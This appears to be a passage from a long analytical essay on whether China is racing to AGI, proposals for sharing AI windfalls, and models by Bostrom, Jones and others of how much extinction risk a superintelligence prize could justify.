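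Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that AGI is Alibaba's primary objective. Transformer answers that Chinese companies invest far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison is somewhat selective, since Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend more than $50 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years. A company with less money may also still have the same goal.

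Amadori and colleagues also cite signs of state interest, including a trillion-yuan investment programme for AI and robotics and reported warnings to Chinese AI leaders not to travel to the United States. The warnings look a little like the secrecy around a weapons programme. But officials reportedly also feared that the Americans might detain people as bargaining chips, which would be a worry in an ordinary trade dispute too.

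The newest evidence concerns the fear of losing control of AI. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks as researchers at Anthropic. According to Thorbecke, the government has released an AI safety framework that warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". In November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

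Beijing may be about to become more cautious, but the framework's warning is weak evidence of that. Aschenbrenner also expects AI progress to accelerate itself, and that is his main reason for wanting to win. American developers have warned of extinction for years while building as fast as they could. The promised legislation is also weak evidence of restraint so far, since the government has been working on a general AI law since 2023. The warning may weaken Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's case, which rested partly on Chinese advisers thinking AGI was far off, because some officials may now take very fast progress more seriously.

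The public evidence supports the claim that Chinese companies want AGI and that their government wants a strong AI industry, but it does not show a state campaign to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues reached much the same judgement in October, and limited it to what China says and does in public.

### What China could build

Even a determined Chinese effort would be short of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less money, so it would make no sense for them to bet everything on computing power and AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, thinks they compete instead on efficiency, getting AI widely used and building it into physical machines. He attributes this partly to the limits they face and partly to Beijing's priorities.

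Even so, Chinese developers have stayed within about four to nine months of the leaders. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that a batch of Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the American ones, at roughly a tenth of the price. But following closely is easier than overtaking, because a follower can learn from published research and the leader's own models. The chip shortage therefore makes China less likely to reach AGI first, especially if AGI is only a year or two away.

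It is much weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders want. A government that lacks the chips to race may look like one that has chosen not to, and it may start racing once it has enough of them.

Export controls have contributed to China's shortage of computing power, and their supporters have a fair case for keeping them. Whether American developers also need to hurry is a separate question. If China lacks the computing power to win soon, the United States can take more time for safety tests than it could against an equal rival.

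### Preparing for a race that somebody else might start

Some strategists would reply that China's present intentions hardly matter, because they could change within a year. Data centres and power stations take much longer to build, so a country that waited for proof of a change could be too late. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) rejects the idea of a single worldwide race but thinks the contest between the United States and China is "genuinely first-past-the-post", since better models, more computing power and more talent will help decide which of them leads the world.

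His own observation that freely available models have consistently closed the gap with the leading ones within months is hard to reconcile with a contest that only the first to finish can win. A Lawfare article objects that military competition in AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly to rivals. The argument for preparing early is stronger if a lead of months could become permanent.

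Others would say that a rival's silence proves little. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, finds that Chinese AI leaders are not writing essays about the future like those of their American counterparts. They may have smaller ambitions, or they may remember that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely vanished from public view after criticising Chinese regulators in 2020.

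Still, China's AI companies publish many of their methods and let anyone download some of their best models, which is the opposite of the silence Flyorov noticed. A very large data centre is also harder to hide than a germ laboratory, although a better training method would be easy to hide.

People who use the argument from silence also need to say what would change their minds. If they treat an ambitious Chinese plan as proof of a race and a modest one as proof of concealment, no evidence could count against their view, and it would fail Popper's requirement that a scientific theory rule something out. The case that China is racing would be much stronger if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, if leading researchers stopped publishing, or if the state took over the largest data centres.

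A government can also prepare without racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as making decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before others. Protecting laboratories from thieves, watching for those warning signs and making nuclear command systems harder to hack do not count as racing in that sense. These steps would be useful if China did start to race, and they would give it less reason to start than a declared drive for dominance would. Rendall and colleagues also suggest sharing safety research with China, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

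The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing to AGI either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer. If the real race is still mostly between American companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh believes, Washington could slow much of it through its own laws, without China's agreement.

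## The case for waiting for the prize and sharing it

Some people who want to slow AI development expect even more from advanced AI than Altman or Andreessen does. They argue that the prize is so large that humanity can wait for it and has little reason to fight over how to divide it.

### What a year's delay costs

Nick Bostrom argued for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), though the paper begins like an argument for haste. As long as the energy of billions of stars goes unused, he reasoned, humanity forgoes lives that people could have lived.

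He estimates how many. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. He assumes that very advanced technology could use each star to power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated people, and all the stars together 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ possible lives are lost, or very roughly 10²⁹ a second. He also gives a lower estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated person would be a person. With 10 billion biological humans around each star, more than ten trillion possible lives are still lost for every second of delay.

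On these figures, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity. But Bostrom argues that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

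By his numbers, a future of a billion years, at 10³⁸ lives a century, would contain 10⁴⁵ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 10⁴³ of them, while a year's delay would lose 10³⁶. The cut would therefore justify a delay of up to 10 million years. Using the lower population estimate shrinks both figures by the same factor, so the answer depends only on the length of the future, and accepting it doesn't require believing in simulated people. By this reckoning, a one-year pause in AI development is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion.

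The argument doesn't depend on settling other galaxies either. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts another 10,000 years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is still worth a century of delay.

(The title can mislead. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers mostly use the phrase for what humanity would lose if it never spread through space, whereas Bostrom used it for the cost of spreading later.)

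### What the case for patience assumes

Bostrom tells utilitarians to minimise existential risk, but that doesn't necessarily mean pausing AI, because waiting has dangers too. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that engineered pandemics had a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, or about 0.03 percentage points a year. If advanced AI would end that danger, a year's pause would have to cut the risk from AI by more than 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is over 300,000 times the one-in-a-billion threshold, but still a small reduction to anyone who thinks AI has a serious chance of killing everybody. If AI would instead help terrorists design pathogens, waiting would reduce the danger from pandemics as well.

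A pause might also never end, which could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a worldwide ban with a 1 percent chance of lasting forever would be about as bad as an extra percentage point of extinction risk. That is a good reason to give any ban an expiry date.

Some economists would object that later benefits should count for less. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the whole future is worth only about a hundred years of present benefits, so a year's delay would have to improve safety by about a percentage point to be worthwhile. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject such discounting for moral purposes. It has ugly results, since at that rate one death today would matter as much as about 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

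A disagreement about who counts is harder to dismiss. Bostrom's main calculation uses an impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people who may never exist when choosing between futures. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. On that view, extinction is bad because of what it does to those people. Bostrom put the loss at about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people alive at the time, or 240 billion years in all. He thought that was a huge disaster but roughly comparable to poverty and disease, so preventing extinction would not automatically come first.

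The person-affecting view may even favour haste. Some people alive today might live to enjoy the distant prize if medicine learned to stop ageing soon enough. In 2003 Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of that below about 1 percent. Those people could gain billions of years of experience, but every year without a cure, old age kills some of them. Someone who holds this view has to weigh those deaths against the risk of a catastrophe, as Bostrom tried to do in his 2026 paper.

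Popper's rule about generations also counts against waiting, at least if the impersonal view is the reason to wait. If a woman dies of cancer during a pause, and a faster programme would have cured her, she bears a burden for the sake of people who do not exist yet. Advocates of a pause can answer that she also had a stake in not being killed by a runaway AI. But that reason concerns living people, and it supports a much shorter wait than 10 million years.

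Bostrom also writes as if one person were choosing for the whole species. A company that waits alone may reduce the total risk very little, because its competitors can carry on. They would need a reason to wait too.

### A thousand times as much to divide

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the size of the prize could supply that reason. He made the argument in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and developed it in a 2024 essay with the same title. "Paretotopian" combines "utopian" with "Pareto-preferred", an economists' term for an outcome that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off.

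When two sides divide a fixed stock of resources, one side's gain is the other's loss. If the stock grows, both can gain, but they may still fight over the increase. Drexler compares growth of 50 percent with thousandfold growth. Suppose each side starts with half of the total. The table shows what each would end up with, as a multiple of what it has now.

| Total resources | Each side, if they split evenly | A side that takes 90 percent | A side left with 10 percent |
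|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 times today's | 1,000 | 1,800 | 200 |

In the first case, the loser ends up with less than a third of what it had, so both sides have strong reasons to fight. In the second, even the loser becomes 200 times richer.

Drexler uses a logarithmic scale for how much people value wealth, so every doubling is equally good, whether it starts from $100,000 or $100 million. On this scale, a side gains as much from taking 90 percent instead of half after a thousandfold expansion as after a small one, because its wealth is multiplied by 1.8 either way. Drexler acknowledges this problem in a footnote and replies that most people care far more about doubling what they have than about doubling a fortune they have not yet received.

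That is probably true, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a side that tries to take more also risks losing its fair share. Suppose a side that tries to seize 90 percent would be left with what it has today if it failed. On the logarithmic scale, with 50 percent growth, the attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 41 percent. With thousandfold growth, the chance has to be above 92 percent. If failure meant a war that left the side poorer than today, the chance would have to be higher still.

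Drexler's proposal also avoids the quarrel that worried Popper. The two sides don't have to agree on what the resources are for, since each can use its share to pursue its own idea of a good society.

But leaders have to anticipate the whole expansion and treat it as one decision, as Drexler stresses. Growth usually comes gradually. At 3.5 percent a year, about the historical rate he gives for the world economy, a thousandfold expansion takes two centuries. At 20 percent, the rate in Amodei's dream scenario for poor countries, it takes 38 years. A government that reconsidered its position every two years would keep facing something like the first row of the table, where grabbing can be the better choice. Fear of losing out in later rounds might restrain it, as might an earlier agreement that it could not easily leave.

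### Goods that stay scarce

In "The Mirage of Abundance" (abstract on PhilPeople), the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues that societies with powerful AI will still have scarcity and the conflicts of interest it causes, so people will still have incentives to misuse AI. He builds on the economist Fred Hirsch, who introduced the term "positional goods" in 1976.

*What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) describes positional goods as scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality. Some are naturally scarce, such as unspoilt landscapes, and nobody can make more paintings by Rembrandt. Other goods are scarce for social reasons, since a status symbol stops working once everybody owns one and a quiet beach is no longer quiet when crowds find it. Growth doesn't help people get positional goods, because access depends on being richer or better qualified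 than others. If a house by the sea costs ten years' income and everybody's income rises a thousandfold, the house will probably still cost about ten years' income.

Hirsch also thought that competition for positional goods wastes effort. When more people want the same few leadership jobs, they all spend longer in education, but no more of them get the jobs.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also predicts that scarcity will persist after AGI. Land will probably become more valuable as the economy grows, and people will still want originals rather than copies, partly because owning one confers status. Laws can also keep goods scarce. In the comments on a LessWrong post called *Post-scarcity is bullshit*, a sceptic argues that prices depend on social structure, since films and software still cost money even though anyone could copy them without limit. Another commenter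 replies that many of the groups the sceptic expects to miss out would have been left to starve a century ago.

The reply is fair, and it shows the limits of Tyssedal's argument. He seems right that AI cannot end scarcity, but abundance could still end hunger, and people usually compete for seaside houses with money. Drexler needs only the weaker claim that the benefits everyone can share will outweigh those only some can have. He expects people to tolerate large differences in wealth more easily when everybody lives well.

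Power is a much harder case, and Drexler concedes that the wish for power over others "remains problematic". Security depends largely on how strong a country is compared with its rivals. In the second row of the table, the side with a tenth of the resources is 200 times richer than before, but its rival, once its equal, now has nine times as much as it does. If the rival builds drones with its share, the smaller side's extra wealth may do little to offset the threat. Territory is positional too, since Beijing and Taipei cannot both govern Taiwan, however rich the two sides become.

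Drexler answers that defences could be good enough to keep the weaker side safe, but he leaves the details for elsewhere. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence, which supports Drexler in the case of the United States and China. Countries without nuclear weapons would have to hope that AI helps defenders more than attackers.

### Promising to share before anyone has won

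An agreement to share should be easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win, because everyone might still be one of those who receive a share. The best-known proposal for companies is the Windfall Clause, which EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* traces to Bostrom. O'Keefe's talk *The Windfall Clause* (2019) connects the proposal to Bostrom's principle that advanced AI should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

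*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. It suggests a threshold of about 1 percent of the world's economic output, which today would be more than $1 trillion a year. For comparison, the oil company Saudi Aramco made about $161 billion in 2022, then a record for a listed company. The amount owed would depend on how large the profits were compared with the world economy. A separate body would distribute the money, for instance to support people who had lost their jobs to AI. That body would be a party to the contract, so in principle it could sue a company that refused to pay.

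O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law allows directors to sign the promise, because it costs little as long as a windfall is unlikely and brings goodwill in the meantime. If a company sees a 1 percent chance of making $2 trillion in some future year and promises to give away a fifth of it, the expected cost is $4 billion. If the chance rises to 50 percent, the expected cost is $200 billion, and shareholders will ask what they are getting for it. Companies therefore have less reason to sign as a windfall becomes more likely.

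OpenAI, which helped fund that report, has already gone back on a similar promise. In 2019 it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above investors' caps to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of them. The nonprofit may do better this way if OpenAI's profits are ordinary, since its shares were already worth about $130 billion. But the caps were meant for extraordinary profits, and the nonprofit can now expect roughly a quarter of those instead of nearly everything above the caps. OpenAI made the change because it needed vast sums for computing power and investors disliked the caps, and any company in a race is likely to have a similar reason to go back on such a promise.

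Even a company that kept such a promise would share only its money. It would still decide what its AI systems did and who could use them, so the promise would not reassure a government that feared domination.

Governments could promise each other more, including a share in controlling the technology, but no court could make the winner keep its promises. Fearon called this a commitment problem in 1995. A country about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China has the same weakness.

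A promise to share is more believable if the other side can punish whoever breaks it. China could hold the United States to a bargain if it kept its nuclear deterrent and enough computing power to restart its own programme, and if its inspectors had access to American data centres from the start. But then the United States would have to give up hope of a decisive strategic advantage.

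## How much risk a large prize can justify

Even if the prize is real and the people who risk their lives for it are the ones who would enjoy it, they still have to decide how much risk to accept. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work this out on a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist. In "Astronomical Waste" he had counted possible future lives, which led him to favour patience.

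Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. Similarly, everyone alive today will die unless medicine improves enormously. He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. Superintelligence could enable medicine to stop ageing. Everybody would then die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year, and live another 1,400 years on average.

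If a launch kills everyone with probability *p*, each person gets an average of (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as *p* is below about 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on assuming very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be about 33 percent. The result also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, Bostrom's middle value, the limit for the 1,400-year case falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

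The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as the permanent dictatorship Aschenbrenner describes. A life expectancy of 1,400 years would make such a dictatorship worse for its victims, because they would live under it for longer.

### Launching now or later

Few people who oppose rushing to build superintelligence want to give it up for ever. Even Yudkowsky seems to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. So it is more useful to compare launching now with launching later, and this comparison gives a very different answer.

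A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, so about 90 percent of people would survive a four-year wait. Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent risk of going badly. Launching now gives each person an 80 percent chance of reaching the prize, while waiting gives them a 90 percent chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well. Waiting is better if the risk has fallen below about 11.6 percent by then.

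The size of the prize barely affects this calculation, because people lose the same prize whether they die waiting or die in the launch. It still matters a little because people also live a few ordinary years during the wait, and the table includes those years.

| Life expectancy after a safe launch | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Risk below which a four-year wait pays, starting from 20 percent |
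|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 18.6% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 11.9% |
| 14,000 years | 99.7% | 11.6% |

Going from 60 years to 1,400 makes people noticeably less willing to wait, but multiplying the prize by ten again changes almost nothing.

Bostrom also works out the best time to launch if safety research keeps reducing the risk that everybody dies. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting the first year cuts it by about 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, but each had only a 50 percent chance of reaching the prize, so the loss is equivalent to 1.25 points and waiting is worth it. The best time to launch in this model is after 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19 percent but another year of waiting would lose about as much as it gained.

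That recommendation is disturbing, and it depends on how fast safety research progresses. If the risk halved every year, the best wait would be 3.9 years and the risk at launch would be about 3 percent. If it fell by only 1 percent a year, the best choice would be to launch immediately at 50 percent risk, because too many people would die before waiting reduced the risk much. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 3 percent discount rate changes that immediate launch to a wait of 29 years.

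Bostrom then allows life after the launch to be better as well as longer. With a 3 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, his formula puts the highest risk that justifies launching at once at about 15 percent if life is no better than now, 25 percent if it is twice as good, 32 percent if ten times as good, and 34 percent if infinitely good. Above 34 percent, people should wait however good the prize is, because waiting improves their chance of getting it.

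This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a large enough prize can justify any risk, but it holds only if waiting makes the launch safer. If safety research achieved nothing, the highest acceptable risk for an infinitely good prize would be 100 percent. An advocate of speed using Bostrom's model should therefore focus more on why another year of safety work would accomplish so little than on how good superintelligence would be.

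### Pausing late, and pausing badly

Bostrom suspects that safety research will go fastest just after developers have built AGI but before they release it widely. Researchers can then test the dangerous system itself instead of guessing what it will be like, and they can use it to help with the work. Progress will slow once they have solved the easiest problems. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to pause at that point for a few months to a few years. It can even make sense to hurry beforehand to reach this productive period sooner.

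Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry assumes that developers will pause when they get there. A company that speeds up now and later finds a competitor two months behind may not feel able to pause for two years.

He also models safety tests that a dangerous system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Repeated tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. They still help if someone is willing to delay the launch when the system fails.

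The case for waiting would be much stronger if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom estimates that if age-related decline fell by 90 percent, people could wait 50 years at a lower risk of death than they now face in ten. If Aguirre's narrower AI tools worked, they would therefore replace some of the benefits of superintelligence and also keep people alive while researchers made superintelligence safe.

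A pause can also go wrong. It might come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. It might push the work into secret or military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while nobody trained large models, making progress explosive once the pause ended. And governments that built a powerful surveillance system to enforce a ban might keep both the system and the ban.

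These dangers vary with the kind of pause. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new police powers and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, so the pause would be short. A worldwide ban could last much longer, and might never end. He suggests, as a middle option, that the United States and China could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

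### What wealth alone can justify

Bostrom measures the prize mainly in years of life, but much of the abundance that AI leaders promise is wealth. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk that would justify. (A journal version followed in 2024.)

In his first model, people can run an advanced AI for as long as they like. Each year of use makes them 10 percent richer and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. For the average American, a year of life is now worth about six times annual consumption (roughly $250,000 compared with about $40,000). This multiple rises as people get richer, so at some point further growth is no longer worth the danger.

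How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists call the curvature of utility. If every doubling of consumption is equally good, as Drexler assumed, the curvature is 1 and people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have accepted a risk of about 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not start in either case. Jones admits that he made up both yearly risk figures.

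In his second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The model gives the highest risk worth taking under different assumptions about the benefits.

| Curvature of utility | Growth of 10 percent a year | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

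With a curvature of 2, there is a ceiling on how good money can make life, which is why the acceptable risk in the middle row is only 7.1 percent even for infinite wealth. If life today scores 6, the highest possible score is 7, and people should accept at most a one in seven chance of losing everything to reach it. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

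Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Halving the death rate from 1 percent a year to half a percent doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and Jones points out that this gain is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Adding it to growth of 10 percent a year raises the limit on acceptable extinction risk from about 5 percent to 29 percent.

Jones and Bostrom largely agree that much longer lives would justify high risks. Bostrom's limit of 97 percent is higher mainly because he multiplies remaining life by 35 and doesn't discount. In Jones's model, wealth by itself justifies little risk unless extra money stays unusually valuable as people get richer. Cheap energy and a free tutor for every child are therefore weak reasons to risk extinction, at least for people who already live comfortably. Poor people gain more from extra income, so in his model they should accept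 more risk to get it.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can raise the limit on acceptable risk. If people discount the future less, the limit for infinite wealth alone falls from 7 percent to 3, since more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30 percent to 91, because every later generation would live longer too. This does not show that haste is best, because the model compares adopting AI only with never adopting it. If humanity could get the same medicine 50 years later at a tenth of the risk, concern for later generations would favour waiting. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to its model and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that some pauses were worthwhile.

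American agencies usually value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the danger and about how well spending reduces it. On average, the best amount to spend was about 8 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion. In a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending did little good. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right figure was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

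Spending to speed up safety research could please people on both sides. In Bostrom's example, the risk starts at 50 percent. If faster research halves the risk each year, instead of cutting it by a tenth, the best time to wait before launch drops from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch drops from 19 percent to 3 percent.

The timing of the benefits also matters. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth depends on many linked tasks, so the large gains have to wait until AI can do nearly all of them. But a criminal might need to break only one link, for instance by hacking the financial system. If the dangers arrive years before the benefits, the prize for launching early is smaller than it looks.

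### Children, later generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusions abhorrent and fears that politicians will act on them. He doubts that the model describes what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would think the question insane. He rejects as paternalistic the idea of gambling with their lives anyway on the theory that they had misunderstood their own interests.

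Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and he adjusts for this caution using figures from health economics. But the adjustment is mild, because someone with the preferences he uses would refuse the coin flip and still accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Some dying patients would take that gamble, but most healthy people probably would not.

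Snap answers to strange questions are also an imperfect guide. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Their families and other representatives underestimated how much they valued the time. Bostrom uses the study to argue that people would want life beyond 70. It also suggests that people are reluctant to give up the years they already have, which is a reason to doubt that they would risk those years on an AI launch.

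A larger objection is that the model leaves out later generations. Parents want their children to have children, and many people care whether humanity continues. One reader imagined a deal that would certainly kill 97 percent of humanity but let the remaining 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Bostrom writes in a footnote that his risk figure could equally stand for the share of people who die, so his simplest model treats this massacre the same as a 97 percent chance of extinction. Most people would find the massacre monstrous, but if they care about later generations, they should think that risk of extinction is even worse, because the massacre leaves survivors who could rebuild.

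Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that this isn't enough to make the launch acceptable. He also saw a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and letting a technology develop. That distinction is reasonable, but the more clearly a developer understands the risk, the less it excuses them.

How much the omission matters depends on how much people value posterity. If each person values humanity's survival as much as 40 extra years of their own life, the limit on acceptable risk in the choice between now and never falls only from 97 percent to 94 percent. If they value it as much as 1,400 extra years, the limit falls to 49 percent. At that higher value, in the choice between now and later, a four-year wait would be worthwhile if it cut a 20 percent risk to 16 percent, rather than the 12 percent required when posterity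 is left out, because humanity would survive the wait even though some people would die during it.

People's actual preferences seem to fall somewhere in between and to be rather unstable. Bostrom points out that governments spend much more on living citizens than on the distant future. But governments also plan to store nuclear waste for longer than any voter will live. In a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, most people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked plainly, but most did when told to imagine that humanity would otherwise have a very long and wonderful future. For those people, at least, the promise of utopia was a reason for more caution.

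Bostrom's general answer is that he has worked out what follows from one moral view, without endorsing it as the whole truth. He suggests that a sensible person might weigh concern for existing people alongside other considerations, and that it helps to know what follows from that concern alone. He also writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls this sort of qualification a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later.

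Philosophers need to be able to explore a view without adopting it, and Bostrom states his restriction in both the introduction and the conclusion. Still, readers will probably remember the surgery analogy and the nautical slogan better than the disclaimers.

Häggström also demands consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's own comparison to surgery supports Häggström here, because a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is sure the operation would add years to the patient's life. Bostrom accepts that the patient would decide, and says that one can study the odds without settling who makes the choice.

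Bostrom's model also shows why the choice can't be left to experts who calculate an average. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. By his formula, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Neither is mistaken, and no launch date suits both. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worse off would favour an earlier date, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. But risking poor people's lives without asking them seems a questionable way to help them.

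Requiring consent can count against a pause as well as a launch, because people who will die during a pause have not agreed to it either, and a majority of the young could outvote them. Popper's ban on trading one generation's misery for another's happiness would raise the same objection to both. Still, exposing someone to a new danger is different from failing to rescue them, and most legal systems treat it more severely. That supports requiring broader agreement for a launch than for a pause of limited length.

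### When the stakes become extreme

Bostrom's simplest model and most of Jones's calculations use expected value, multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding up the results. Philosophers disagree about whether to trust this method when the stakes are enormous.

In a 2009 paper, "Pascal's Mugging", Bostrom imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the mugger keeps increasing the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough prize makes a gamble better than any sure thing, however small the chance of winning.

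Fanaticism is hard to avoid. In an example from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, a woman with one year to live can swap it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. That seems a good trade. She can then keep swapping, each time multiplying the years by ten and her chance of getting them by 0.999. Every swap looks as good as the first, but after 10,000 of them her chance of living at all is less than 1 in 20,000. Anyone who thinks she should stop has to accept either that at some point a tiny reduction in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, or that a series of improvements can leave her worse off. Hayden Wilkinson, in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022), argues that the ways of avoiding fanaticism have such strange consequences that it may be better to accept it.

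One way to avoid justifying extreme risks is to put a ceiling on how valuable an outcome can be. Jones does this for wealth when he uses a curvature of 2. With a curvature of 1 there is no ceiling, and in his model infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result he calls "unappealing". But if the ceiling applied to everything of value, saving another billion lives would hardly matter once total value was close to it.

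Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. This would justify refusing the mugger, but it could also let a company ignore a one in a million chance of disaster in each of a thousand experiments, even though the experiments together carry a risk of about one in a thousand.

Most arguments for building AI quickly are not fanatical in this sense. A developer who accepts a 10 percent risk of disaster for a 90 percent chance of curing ageing may be reckless, but ignoring tiny probabilities would not change that developer's calculation. Advocates of patience are more open to the charge of fanaticism. The arithmetic in "Astronomical Waste" implies that a year's pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion, a reduction nobody could measure. Anyone who distrusts Pascal's mugger should distrust that argument too, and base the case for a pause on risks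 large enough to estimate.

If the prize is truly infinite, a launch with a 90 percent risk has the same expected value as one with a 1 percent risk, because any nonzero fraction of infinity is still infinite. The calculation that Pinker attributes to utopians therefore gives them no reason to hurry, or even to prefer a safe route to a dangerous one. The obvious fix is to choose whatever gives the best chance of getting the prize. Under that rule, waiting is better whenever it improves the chance. Bostrom's formula gives the same result as the prize grows without limit.

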